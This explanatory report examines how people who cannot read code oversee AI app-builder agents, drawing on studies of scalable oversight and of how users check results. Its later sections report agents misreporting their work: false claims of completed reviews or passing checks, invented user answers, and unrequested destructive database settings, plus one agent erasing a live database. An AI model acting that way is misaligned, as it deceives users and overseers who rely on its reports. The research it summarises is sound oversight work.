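# Overseeing coding agents on behalf of users who cannot read the code

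## What can the user of an AI app builder see?

An AI app builder is a consumer product in which the customer describes an app in plain language and an AI model writes the code, runs it and puts the result on the internet. Lovable and Replit are two of the best-known. Many of their customers have never programmed. They can read the model's messages and click around in the finished app, but they cannot read the code, so it is hard for them to know whether the software does what they asked for.

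The model inside an app builder is a coding agent. While a chatbot only answers with text, a coding agent edits files, runs commands, reads the output and goes on to the next step, often over many steps, before reporting back. Professional programmers use coding agents too, but an app builder also supplies the server, the database and the web address, so the customer never has to deal with them. In January 2025, as Replit was turning to customers who knew nothing about code, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Semafor that anyone building software with a bare AI model would first have to rent a server and install programming tools on it. Most people, he said, would give up at that point.

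People often call this way of making software vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and AI researcher, coined the term in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described accepting every change the model proposed, no longer reading the diffs (the listings of changed lines), and pasting error messages back without comment. He could have read the code but chose not to, and he recommended the method for little more than throwaway weekend projects. Many people now also apply the term to professionals who let a model write all their code but still review it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, rejects that usage in favour of "agentic programming". The term also covers people who cannot read the code.

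*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found no agreement on how much checking vibe coding involves. Its minimum definition requires only that a person states what they want in natural language and a model generates and revises the code. In the stricter form, the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the result mainly by watching how it behaves. A programmer can move between the two forms, but someone who cannot read code can use only the stricter one.

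That difference limits what we can learn about non-coders from the early research. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, collected 35 videos of vibe coding, all by people with some programming expertise, and analysed five of them closely. They saw programmers scan code quickly, test the app and take over by hand when the model got stuck, and they concluded that vibe coding still depends on programming expertise.

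### How many people build this way

The companies count different things, and nobody outside them has checked the counts. Lovable was approaching 8 million users in November 2025, and those users were starting about 100,000 new products a day (Çıtak, 2025, *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*). A year later, Elena Verna, who runs growth at Lovable, reported 1.2 million new projects a week (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*).

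The best figure on who these people are comes from Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which reports that 80% of the people building were in "self-identified non-technical roles", based on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a user survey. The Next Web shortened this to 80% who identify as non-technical, which is a slightly stronger claim because some people in non-technical roles, such as founders and designers, read code well. If the share also held for the 8 million users Lovable had the previous autumn, more than six million of them would have non-technical jobs, though some registered users may not be active builders.

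Replit's number is larger but harder to use, because it doesn't show what share of users do not program. The company says that more than 50 million people build on it, as reported in the summer of 2026 in Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. Replit began as a website where beginners could run code in a browser, and Bowden (2026), in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*, counts students, teachers and engineers among its users.

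### One request, step by step

Suppose the manager of a small physiotherapy clinic, who does not code, opens an app builder and types, "Build a booking page where patients choose a free time and get a confirmation by email. Staff should see the day's appointments." So far, only those two sentences exist, and she can see both. They leave open what happens when two patients pick the same time and who counts as staff, among other things. The agent will have to settle these points by asking her or by choosing for her.

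The user may see a plan before the agent changes any code. In Lovable's Plan mode, the agent investigates, writes a plan that she can edit, and waits for her approval before changing code, according to Lovable's *Brainstorm in Plan mode*. Replit's agent often proposes a plan without being asked. The plan is the last stage at which everything the agent has produced is in ordinary language, apart from an occasional file name. Planning is optional in Lovable, which stays in Build mode unless the user switches. In Build mode, her message leads straight to changes in the project.

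The agent's working loop begins when the product sends the model her request and information about the project. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction to do something such as create a file or run a command. The product carries out the instruction and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. For the clinic, the first turns might produce a calendar page, a form, a small server program that saves a booking and another that sends the email. Commands then install ready-made components and assemble the app. When a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries something else. The work record is the log of all these calls, file changes and outputs.

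There may be thousands of lines of code by this point. In the chat, the manager sees the current step, the names of the files that are changing and the tools in use. One click in Lovable opens a Details view with a timeline of every step and a second tab for the file changes. This view opens where the preview of the app usually appears, so she cannot see the record and the app at the same time. Most of the record is also technical, so she could learn from it that the agent changed eleven files, but not whether the changes were right.

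The timeline also shows any tests that ran. A software test compares what the app does with what it should do, for example by booking ten o'clock twice and confirming that the second attempt fails. Lovable's agent can open the app in a browser, click its buttons and take screenshots, and it can write and run tests of the pages and the server programs. Lovable says most of these tools run only when the user asks for them, so a manager who does not know to ask may get an app that nobody has tested in this way. Few people would notice that a test was missing from a long list of unfamiliar steps.

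When the agent finishes, it writes a work report, a closing message that gives its own account of what it changed, ran and achieved. The report is short and in the manager's language, so she will probably rely on it more than on anything else. But the model writes the report the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in the loop itself forces the report to match the record. The report may also cover a lot of work. Lovable's agent can spend up to 10 hours on a single request, and it uses the last half hour to wrap up and summarise what is done and what remains.

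The preview beside the chat is a running copy of the app. The manager chooses Tuesday at ten, types an invented name and sees "Booking confirmed". The app may have saved the appointment and sent the email, but her screen would look the same if the page only kept the appointment in the browser's memory until she closed the tab, and showed the confirmation whether or not an email went out.

The difference is in the database, which Lovable and Replit both build into their products. It holds the appointments and the rules about who may read or change them. The manager normally sees the data through pages the agent built, which do not show the rules. When she logs in as staff, she sees the day's list, and she would see the same list even if any stranger could download it. Lovable also has a beta feature that provides separate test and live environments, which keep experiments away from real data.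 This matters because an agent that can alter a live database can also erase it, as Replit's agent did to one customer's in July 2025.

Finally, the manager presses a button to publish the app, which gives it a public web address. Lovable scans for security problems before publication, so she may also see a list of findings. Patients can now use the app, entering their names, their phone numbers and perhaps the reason for their visit. They are third parties, meaning people who use the finished app, or whose data it holds, and who had no part in building it. They see even less than the manager does, because they have no chat, plan or record.

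Third parties probably far outnumber builders. Lovable put monthly visits to the apps built on it at 720 million in June 2026 and over 900 million in August (*We just raised $400M in Series C funding*, 2026). Verna reported more than a billion by November. One person can make many visits, but the totals are too high for these apps to be mostly private experiments.

### Four things the screen does not settle

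Before she publishes, the manager needs to know whether the output is real, tested, complete and safe to release. "Does it work?" is too broad a question, because the output can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a booking page that saves nothing is not real, even though it cannot leak bookings. Another page may save every booking correctly, and pass a dozen tests of this, but still show the whole list to anyone who requests it.

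She can make some progress on the first by herself. If she closes the browser, logs in on her phone and finds the Tuesday appointment there, and if the email has arrived, then that booking was real. But she has checked only one booking on one day, and an email to a patient with an unusual address, or the fiftieth email of the morning, might still not arrive.

A user can't tell by looking at an app whether it has been tested. Even people who work near engineers have this problem. *Anyone can now bring their ideas into the company* (McLachlan, 2026) describes designers and support staff who know what should change in their company's product and try to change it themselves, but can't show the engineers that the change works. Replit published the piece on its blog to introduce a product, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Unlike these employees, the clinic manager has no one but herself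 to convince.

Judging whether the app is complete requires knowing what it should do, and she knows the clinic better than any engineer. She knows that patients cancel on the day, that one therapist works alternate Fridays and that new patients need a longer slot. But she cannot see whether the code handles any of this. She can easily spot a missing button, but she won't notice a missing rule, such as the one for alternate Fridays, until the app gets the schedule wrong.

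Safety is the hardest of the four for her to judge by using the app, because it concerns what other people could do with it. A guide to Lovable from freeCodeCamp, a nonprofit that teaches programming, lists what users should know before they publish, including what data the app collects, where it is stored and who can view or change it. The answers are in the code and the settings. The guide recommends asking Lovable to explain any code the user does not understand, which is sensible but still relies on the agent's own account of its work. *Vibe Coding* sets a much stricter limit. It recommends vibe-coded software mainly for disposable projects, used by their author or by a few collaborators who understand and accept the risks, which the clinic's patients are not in a position to do.

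### An everyday case of scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study the manager's problem under the name "scalable oversight", which means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. They were mostly worried about a future in which AI systems outdo every human expert and there might be nobody who can tell good work from bad. This is hard to study because if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether a method of supervising it succeeded.

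In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around the difficulty, which she called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which the model's ability is sandwiched between that of non-experts and experts. A non-expert then guides the model, using the aids the experimenter wants to test but no help from an expert. At the end, experts judge the result. If they find it good, the aids worked, and there is some reason to hope that similar aids would help when no human expert is left to ask.

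The clinic already has the first two layers of the sandwich test in the manager and the agent she guides, which writes code far better than she can. A competent engineer could judge whether the code is sound, but her case is harder than the experiment because no engineer will check it. She learns of a fault when a patient turns up for an appointment that nobody recorded, or she never learns of it.

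Professionals are also reading less of the code. Masad told Platformer that most engineers no longer look at it, though he has a product to sell. He added that Replit's own engineers do look at the code before a release, although the company is automating more and more of that review. The clinic has no one who can read the code and make that final check.

Meanwhile, the amount of work behind a single request keeps growing. In November 2026 Replit (2026) introduced Missions, in which the user sets an outcome, a budget and boundaries, and a group of agents plans, builds and tests towards that outcome. As a trial, Replit had such a group build a system for monitoring its applications, which took two days on a budget of $3,000. Nobody, coder or not, is likely to follow two days of work by many agents step by step. The user instead has to say at the start what would count as success and decide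 afterwards whether it happened. Missions helps with the first task by asking questions during setup. Replit's engineers could also do the second because they had set measurable targets for speed and reliability and knew what the measurements meant.

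## Can people who do not code tell when the result is wrong?

People who do not code can sometimes tell, if the fault shows on the screen and they happen to try the broken part. Few researchers have watched non-coders check software. In *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding*, Lin and Zou (2026) observed 28 teachers with no programming background, 15 of them still in training, as each spent half an hour building a teaching app. The teachers shared their screens and said aloud what they were thinking. Ten experienced users of AI coding tools did the same while building apps from the teachers' requests.

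The teachers tested little, and almost entirely by hand. One checked only that a quiz moved from the first question to the next, and said, "I didn't try all the wrong answers." They judged the teaching far more critically. One rejected red feedback because children would read it as an error, and another turned a classroom tool into an after-school one because young children would lose patience if it responded slowly. A trainee who had imagined an AI tutor for every pupil built a set of course modules instead, because they had no idea how to build or test a tutor.

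The experts did not read the code line by line either. They split the app into parts and tested each one separately, and some wrote down beforehand what would count as success. They also had the AI generate test cases for common user actions. One expert still complained that all generated code looks clean, so a reviewer can no longer tell from its appearance where to look for problems.

Half an hour is short, and a teacher might test an app again before using it with a class. Lin and Zou also did not count the faults people missed. But Geng, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, saw a similar reliance on the running app in one-hour sessions with 19 programming students on Replit, nine of them from an introductory course. The students mostly tested the app or asked for fixes, and rarely opened the code. If people who can read some code seldom look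 at it, whether they notice a fault depends largely on how well they test.

### What people say about their own checking

Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers with no programming training, 54 novices who had taken a course or built a few small projects, and 54 professionals. All of them rated their agreement with statements such as "I run AI-generated code without checking it first" on a five-point scale.

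Fawzy and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups' responses to six statements about code quality. The typical non-developer agreed that AI-generated code is often fragile and that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems, so the non-developers were not naive about such code in general.

The groups differed more in what they did when something went wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to send another prompt instead of looking for the cause themselves, and more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. Some non-developers, but no professionals, said they never do.

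Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", in which people know the code may be wrong but are less able to do anything about it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and some of their own results weaken it. All three groups gave similar answers to five of the seven statements about checking. Non-developers were not significantly more likely to say that they run code unchecked, trust code they do not understand, run it once to see if it works, or ask the AI to find its own mistakes. They were also about as likely as professionals to say that they test or review the code carefully. The groups did differ on reprompting and giving up, but experience accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers about reprompting and about 7% in answers about giving up.

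Professionals and non-coders may also mean different things when they report reviewing code carefully. The professional may have read the code, while the non-coder has probably clicked through the result.

The differences between the groups disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI reported more checking and less reprompting, whichever group they belonged to. None of the three measures by itself clearly predicted whether people gave up on debugging. These results do not show that non-coders check as well as programmers do, because coding without AI is a large part of what separates the groups, and 46% of the non-developers never did any. The results suggest that people learn to check by writing code, which app builders let them skip.

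All of this is self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. Participants also chose their own experience groups. Fawzy and colleagues had answers from four weeks earlier for 96 of them, and 25 had changed group since then, although only one had moved between non-developer and professional. Most of the non-developers used ChatGPT, and fewer than a third made web or mobile apps, so they may not be typical of the people who build on Lovable or Replit.

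### A test with warnings and a bonus

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether marketing and sales professionals could find an AI's mistakes, which is different from knowing that AI makes them. The first survey had ten participants and the second had 18. None had worked in programming or data science, but all used marketing data at work at least once a month.

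The participants judged an AI's answers to eight questions about an imaginary television company, based on 27 weeks of its sales and marketing figures. The first three questions built on one another. They asked for new variables that help to predict sales, the best model for predicting sales, and the levels of advertising, price and so on that would maximise sales according to that model. The fourth asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The rest asked why sales differed between weeks with similar marketing, what makes sales grow over several weeks, why sales peaked on certain dates, and what effects promotions and discounts have.

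Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote and ran code for each question, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected the explanation where necessary, so the participants had an accurate report of the work, which users of an app builder cannot count on. The approach described in each report had at least one flaw.

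Virk and Liu also tried to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

The first ten participants found real flaws, including technical ones, but they found none of them reliably. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In the third task, for example, the model had covered only spending levels the company had tried before. Spending more on advertising than ever before is an obvious idea for someone in marketing, yet nobody pointed out that the model had excluded it. Nobody named the variables missing from the first task either, and most people didn't notice that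 the analysis of sales peaks left out the time of year.

In all three cases the fault was something missing. Virk and Liu noticed that people were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one, so the manager of the physiotherapy clinic may not notice if the app lacks the rule about alternate Fridays. Some participants also objected to things that were right. One wanted more data for testing the model than for training it, the reverse of normal practice. An app builder's agent might well act on a complaint like that and make the software worse.

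For the second survey, Virk and Liu generated new answers and changed how they presented them. Each participant saw four answers set out as separate steps and four that also gave two alternatives to each step, so nine people judged each version of each task. The layout made the most difference to whether people noticed a flaw in the pricing task, where the model had tested a single price instead of the whole range. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed it. In the second, 8 of 9 noticed it when the answer was set out in steps, but only 4 of 9 did when the answer also gave alternatives.

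A gap of four people could easily be chance in groups this small, and clear steps did not help much with any other flaw. The alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the other tasks, people who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, even though the alternatives were not directly related to those flaws. Perhaps any interface feature that makes people stop and think is useful.

Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and the models in today's app builders are far more capable. They would be less likely to test only one price and report it as the best. But Virk and Liu measured how well people find mistakes, and a better model does not improve that. It may even make mistakes harder to find, because people look less carefully for rare errors and training can make wrong answers more convincing.

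The participants also had nothing to try out and could only read, which some disliked. A chief marketing officer wanted figures or a chart as evidence and complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results." Users of an app builder have the app itself, which should help them, but seeing software produce output can also mislead. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) summarises studies of spreadsheet users from before language models. These studies found that people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one, and that merely seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), some later studies found that checking data by eye worked, while others found that it led to overconfidence.

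### A teacher who kept testing

Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming experience, tested an app for far longer than anyone in these studies. She wanted software to manage class trips and wrote most of a detailed specification in Romanian, with rules such as a minimum age for pupils and a limit on class size. Christian Mancas, a computer engineer who specialises in databases, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio, which builds apps from written requests, produced the first version in about seven minutes, and the pair spent more than 24 hours testing it (Mancas and Mancas, 2026, *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*).

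They found many faults by using the app. In one financial table, the headings had shifted one column to the left, so each was above the wrong figures. As the specification required, the calendar did not offer birth dates before 2013, but the app accepted them when someone typed them in. It also accepted dates in the future. It let one class make the same trip twice on the same day and another take a trip in the year 1. Finding such faults takes some knowledge of schools and a willingness to type in absurd things, but not the ability to read code.

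Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, then describe how they sent the agent their list of faults, tested what came back and sent a new list. Each time, the agent said it had done and verified everything, but the first two times this was untrue. For instance, it listed a backup in Microsoft Access format that Access could not open, and described subtotals that were missing from the app's reports. After the third set of repairs, nearly everything worked, and a final test of the whole app found no new faults.

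The process took more than 56 hours of human work, about 80% of it by the teacher. The AI worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes, so people spent about 17 hours checking and writing up faults for every hour it worked. The developer had built a version in Access by himself, from the same specification, in about four hours.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that even non-developers can obtain a bug-free app this way. Their experience shows that a patient person who knows the job can find many faults and get them fixed, but no amount of testing can prove that an app is bug-free. The teacher was also not working alone, was already skilled at using Access, and had just completed a Google course in which she built more than 20 things with AI. A clinic manager with an evening to spare and no database specialist to ask should expect less.

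### Who is good at vibe coding

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, gave 100 university students in Zurich a chat window and a preview of the app, and hid the code. The students had to reproduce existing apps or add features to them, and one app's labels gave no clue to its purpose. They could explore working samples as much as they liked, so they had a better standard to test against than most customers of an app builder have. A grader scored how well the finished apps behaved, and the average was 45% of the maximum.

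The students also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and they wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a lay reader. Those who did better in computer science tended to build better apps (a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and so did better writers (0.29). Together the two skills accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores, with computer science contributing roughly twice as much as writing. After Thorgeirsson and colleagues adjusted for general reasoning, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing was no longer statistically significant.

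Nobody could see the code, so reading it cannot explain why the students who knew more computer science did better. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students may have learned to break a problem into parts and specify exactly what a program should do. The experts Lin and Zou observed worked this way. Frequent AI use did not seem to teach these skills, because students who used language models more often tended to build slightly worse apps (a correlation of −0.26).

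All 100 students had completed an introductory computer science course, so none were non-coders. The score also combines two abilities, asking for the right thing and noticing when the app gets it wrong, and someone could be good at only one of them. Still, the results give little reason to think that everyone does equally well when the code is hidden.

### Faults that use reveals and faults it does not

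Skill and patience only help with faults that leave some sign. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, had Lovable and two AI models each build four small apps and then change them three times. They compared every version with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

Anyone would notice some of these failures. In the image galleries, for example, clicking on a small picture opened a different one. Other failures appeared only after a particular action. A user's favourite pictures seemed correct until the page reloaded. The app then marked other pictures as favourites, because it had saved the positions of the chosen pictures rather than the pictures themselves. In one shop, a discount code failed only if the basket held a limited-edition item.

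A later change could also break something that had worked. After a request to allow several speakers in the same time slot, all three systems dropped the rule that a workshop speaker could have only one slot. A user who had tested the rule on the first day would have had no obvious reason to test it again.

A non-coder can find faults like these by reloading the page, typing in strange values and repeating old tests after every change. Reading the app's own messages is a poor substitute for these tests. Vir and colleagues give the example of a shop that displays "Discount applied!" while the total stays the same, so a shopper has to check the total to notice the problem.

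We do not know how many people would check. Vir and colleagues did the checking themselves, using written expectations. No researchers in these studies planted known faults in an app and counted how many a non-coder found. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) asked 30 people to decide whether to release apps made for them, but it measured which app they preferred and trusted, not whether they found faults, and people can trust a faulty app.

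Rachel Thomas, who works at an AI company, writes in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) that people often take weeks or even months to tell whether vibe-coded software is any good. Her essay is mainly about developers, who can at least read the code once they become suspicious.

Wrong calculations can stay hidden for even longer. The clinic manager can check one patient's bill by adding it up by hand, but she can't check the app's forecast of next month's bookings until the month is over. Even then, she may blame the weather for a wrong forecast. The marketing professionals faced this difficulty, because a sales estimate from a bad model looks just like one from a good model.

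Vir and colleagues looked only for failures that a user could in principle see, so we can learn nothing from their 23 examples about faults with no visible sign, which include many security faults. The manager can log out and try to open the staff page, and if it opens, she has found a serious fault without reading any code. If it does not open, she still does not know whether a stranger could request the same records directly from the database.

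The school-trips app contained another fault of this kind, which the developer, Christian Mancas, found when he tried to run the app's exported database script in other database programs. The agent had added the instruction ON DELETE CASCADE to every link between tables, though nobody had asked for it. When someone deletes a record, this instruction makes the database also delete all the records that depend on it. Mancas and Mancas explain that deleting one county could remove its towns, schools, classes and trips, along with the list of pupils who went on them, for a total of hundreds of rows in seven other tables.

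The teacher could have discovered the danger by deleting a county and checking what was left, but she would have needed a reason to try it, and on real data the test would have destroyed the records. The agent's report mentioned the instruction once, in brackets, in a description of the export file. Someone who does not know databases could not tell from those three words in capitals that data might be lost. When the pair complained, the agent reported removing the instruction from the export script, but it is still unclear what the running app does when someone deletes a county.

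## How often do agents misreport their own work?

An unfaithful claim is a statement in an agent's work report that the work record contradicts or does not support, such as "all tests pass" when the agent ran no tests. In the sample that comes closest to showing how common these claims are, 37% of reports contained at least one. Other researchers' figures range from about 5% to 80%, mostly because they counted different things.

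An agent can report faithfully on an app that doesn't work, for example by writing "I could not get the emails to send." It can also finish a job and misdescribe what it did.

### What the false claims are about

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. The researchers looked for cases in which a developer challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They were able to sort 339 of these claims into four categories and eleven subtypes.

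| Category | What the agent misreported | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | A number | 11 | Reported 14 items on a to-do list that held ten |
| | An action | 13 | Counted a chart button among the places where it had added a tooltip, when it had only imported the tooltip's code |
| | The result of a check | 21 | Reported "All clean" after keeping one line of a code checker's output, which did not show that the code was free of errors |
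| Misattributed evidence (28) | Where information came from | 3 | Named the wrong part of the app as the source of some page code |
| | Which thing it had changed | 13 | Edited a list on the settings page and reported the change as made to a different panel |
| | Which version held the work | 12 | Reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (235) | Whether everything was done | 110 | Reported "All changes are in place" when some controls still had text boxes instead of the drop-down list the task called for |
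| | Whether it works in every promised situation | 71 | Promised that a search would now show all serious findings, although the page still asked for only 100 |
| | Whether a partial check proves that the whole works | 56 | Reported that a plugin should start normally after trying it only with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers; it still froze |
| Faulty explanations (42) | The cause of a problem | 25 | Blamed one audio component for silent playback without having isolated it |
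| | A technical rule | 17 | Explained that a program prints no closing message in its trial mode, until the user produced a trial run with the message in it |

A claim can belong to more than one subtype, so the numbers add up to slightly more than 339. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. The share may be lower in reports generally, because developers easily notice when a feature still fails but may not comment on a wrong explanation of a bug.

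In one case, a developer wanted changes added to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent combined the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the main copy of the project, and the pull request took its code from a contributor's own copy. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next attempt also failed to reach the contributor's copy, but it eventually found that copy, sent the changes there and confirmed that they had arrived.

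In another case, the agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but for an older version. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

Both agents had real evidence for something close to what they reported. Anyone who asked for proof could have received 225 passing tests or a successful health check. To see the problem, they would have had to ask which copy of the project the tests ran on, or which version of the service the health check covered.

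### How many reports contain one

Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions to estimate how common unfaithful claims are, because claims that somebody has already challenged can't show this. They took one report from each session where they could, which gave them 435 suitable reports. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of the reports with unfaithful claims, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

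The annotators did not call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. When they could not settle a claim from the record, they left it unresolved, so the true number of affected reports could be higher. In 409 of the reports, they could settle 2,356 claims, or nearly six per report. A report with a false claim will often contain several true ones, so checking one or two claims at random may miss it.

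The 37.24% figure applies to this sample and is not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, and taking one report per session made reports from short sessions more likely to be selected than reports from long ones.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much work followed when a developer challenged a claim. Across 286 cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further turns by the developer and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than half an hour. These times exclude the developer's reading, thinking and typing between messages.

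About 40% of the developers' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that still did not work, and the comparison cannot separate this from dissatisfaction with the report.

### Reviews that left files unread

An agent overclaims when it reports work, or a degree of completion, that its own work record shows did not happen. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this by checking whether an agent had opened every file in a review, which a program can do from the record.

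The OverclaimBench test suite has five tasks. The agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of cloud infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. Each model can take in all the files for a task at once. Nothing was broken or missing, and the prompts included a request for the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

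Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

An AI judge then compared each final report with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything in 409, did not mention that the review was incomplete in 213, and admitted it in 152. The reports therefore misled the reader in 622 incomplete reviews, or 80.4%.

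That percentage excludes the 366 runs in which the agent opened every file. Across all 1,140 runs, about 55% of reports were misleading, and about 36% contained an explicit false claim of full coverage. The 36% figure is more comparable to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, because they counted false or unsupported statements but not omissions.

When the twelve models left a review incomplete, the rate at which they misled the reader ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Among the models that attempted all five tasks, misleading reports as a share of all runs ranged from 36% for Opus 5 to 75% for GPT-5.6-luna. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which attempted two tasks, the share was 85%.

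They also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 8 of its 100 runs, but in 54 it did not mention that its review was incomplete. When Opus 5 had not read everything, it either said so (25 runs) or falsely claimed that it had (36 runs). Someone who looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 the most reliable of the twelve, although its reports misled the reader far more often than those of Opus 5.

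Each task also contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The false claim itself did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, at 76.8%. Detection depended on whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents that had read them reported the defect 83.2% of the time, and those that had not almost never did.

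The admission still helps the user. If an agent tells the manager of the physiotherapy clinic that it skipped the files that control who can log in, she can ask it to go back and read them, which she would have no reason to do if it had told her that it reviewed everything.

In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of a task and report back. Agents that had to use subagents covered more files. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Products that use groups of agents, such as Replit's Missions, may therefore get more done without reporting their work to the user more reliably.

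These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks, which give an agent far more reading to skip than a request to move a button would. Smyth and colleagues used large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

### Why other counts come out differently

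Measured rates of misreporting depend partly on who has to notice the false claim. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim that something worked or was finished.

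The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of all reports. It works out at about 3,640 episodes, or roughly 18 for every 100 sessions. The count excludes false claims that developers believed or fixed without complaining. Yang and colleagues checked reports whether or not anyone had objected, and found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100. The two studies used different definitions and only some of the same data, but the gap suggests that developers leave many false claims unchallenged.

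Tang and colleagues could see how 1,504 of the episodes ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The data include only episodes in which a developer objected, so these figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes before anyone complains.

Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent over that period, so the share could grow without false reports becoming more common. Agents run from the command line also became a larger part of the data, and inaccurate self-reporting made up more of their episodes (26.66%, against 20.36% for agents inside a code editor). The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

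How often agents misreport their work also depends on the people and the work involved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the AI research organisation Transluce, used an AI judge with the same instructions on two collections of sessions. The judge looked for "overselling", where the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence showed. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. Since the instructions were the same, the difference must come from the sessions, which involved different people, tasks and models.

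Few of these cases were severe. The judge used that rating when the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant, and applied it to overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user had to ask where the answers had come from.

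Transluce's 34.7% is close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, and both come from SWE-chat, but Transluce judged whole sessions while Yang and colleagues judged single reports. A session often contains several reports, so the session figure should have been clearly higher if both had used the same definition. Transluce's definition was probably stricter, because it left out errors too minor to mislead the user about what to do next.

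The rate is lower under a stricter definition. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents. The coding agents received a requirement in ordinary language and a few examples, which is roughly what a customer gives an app builder. The researchers examined 61 final reports, 42 from projects started from scratch and 19 from attempts to improve a working agent. They counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it, and found nine such reports.

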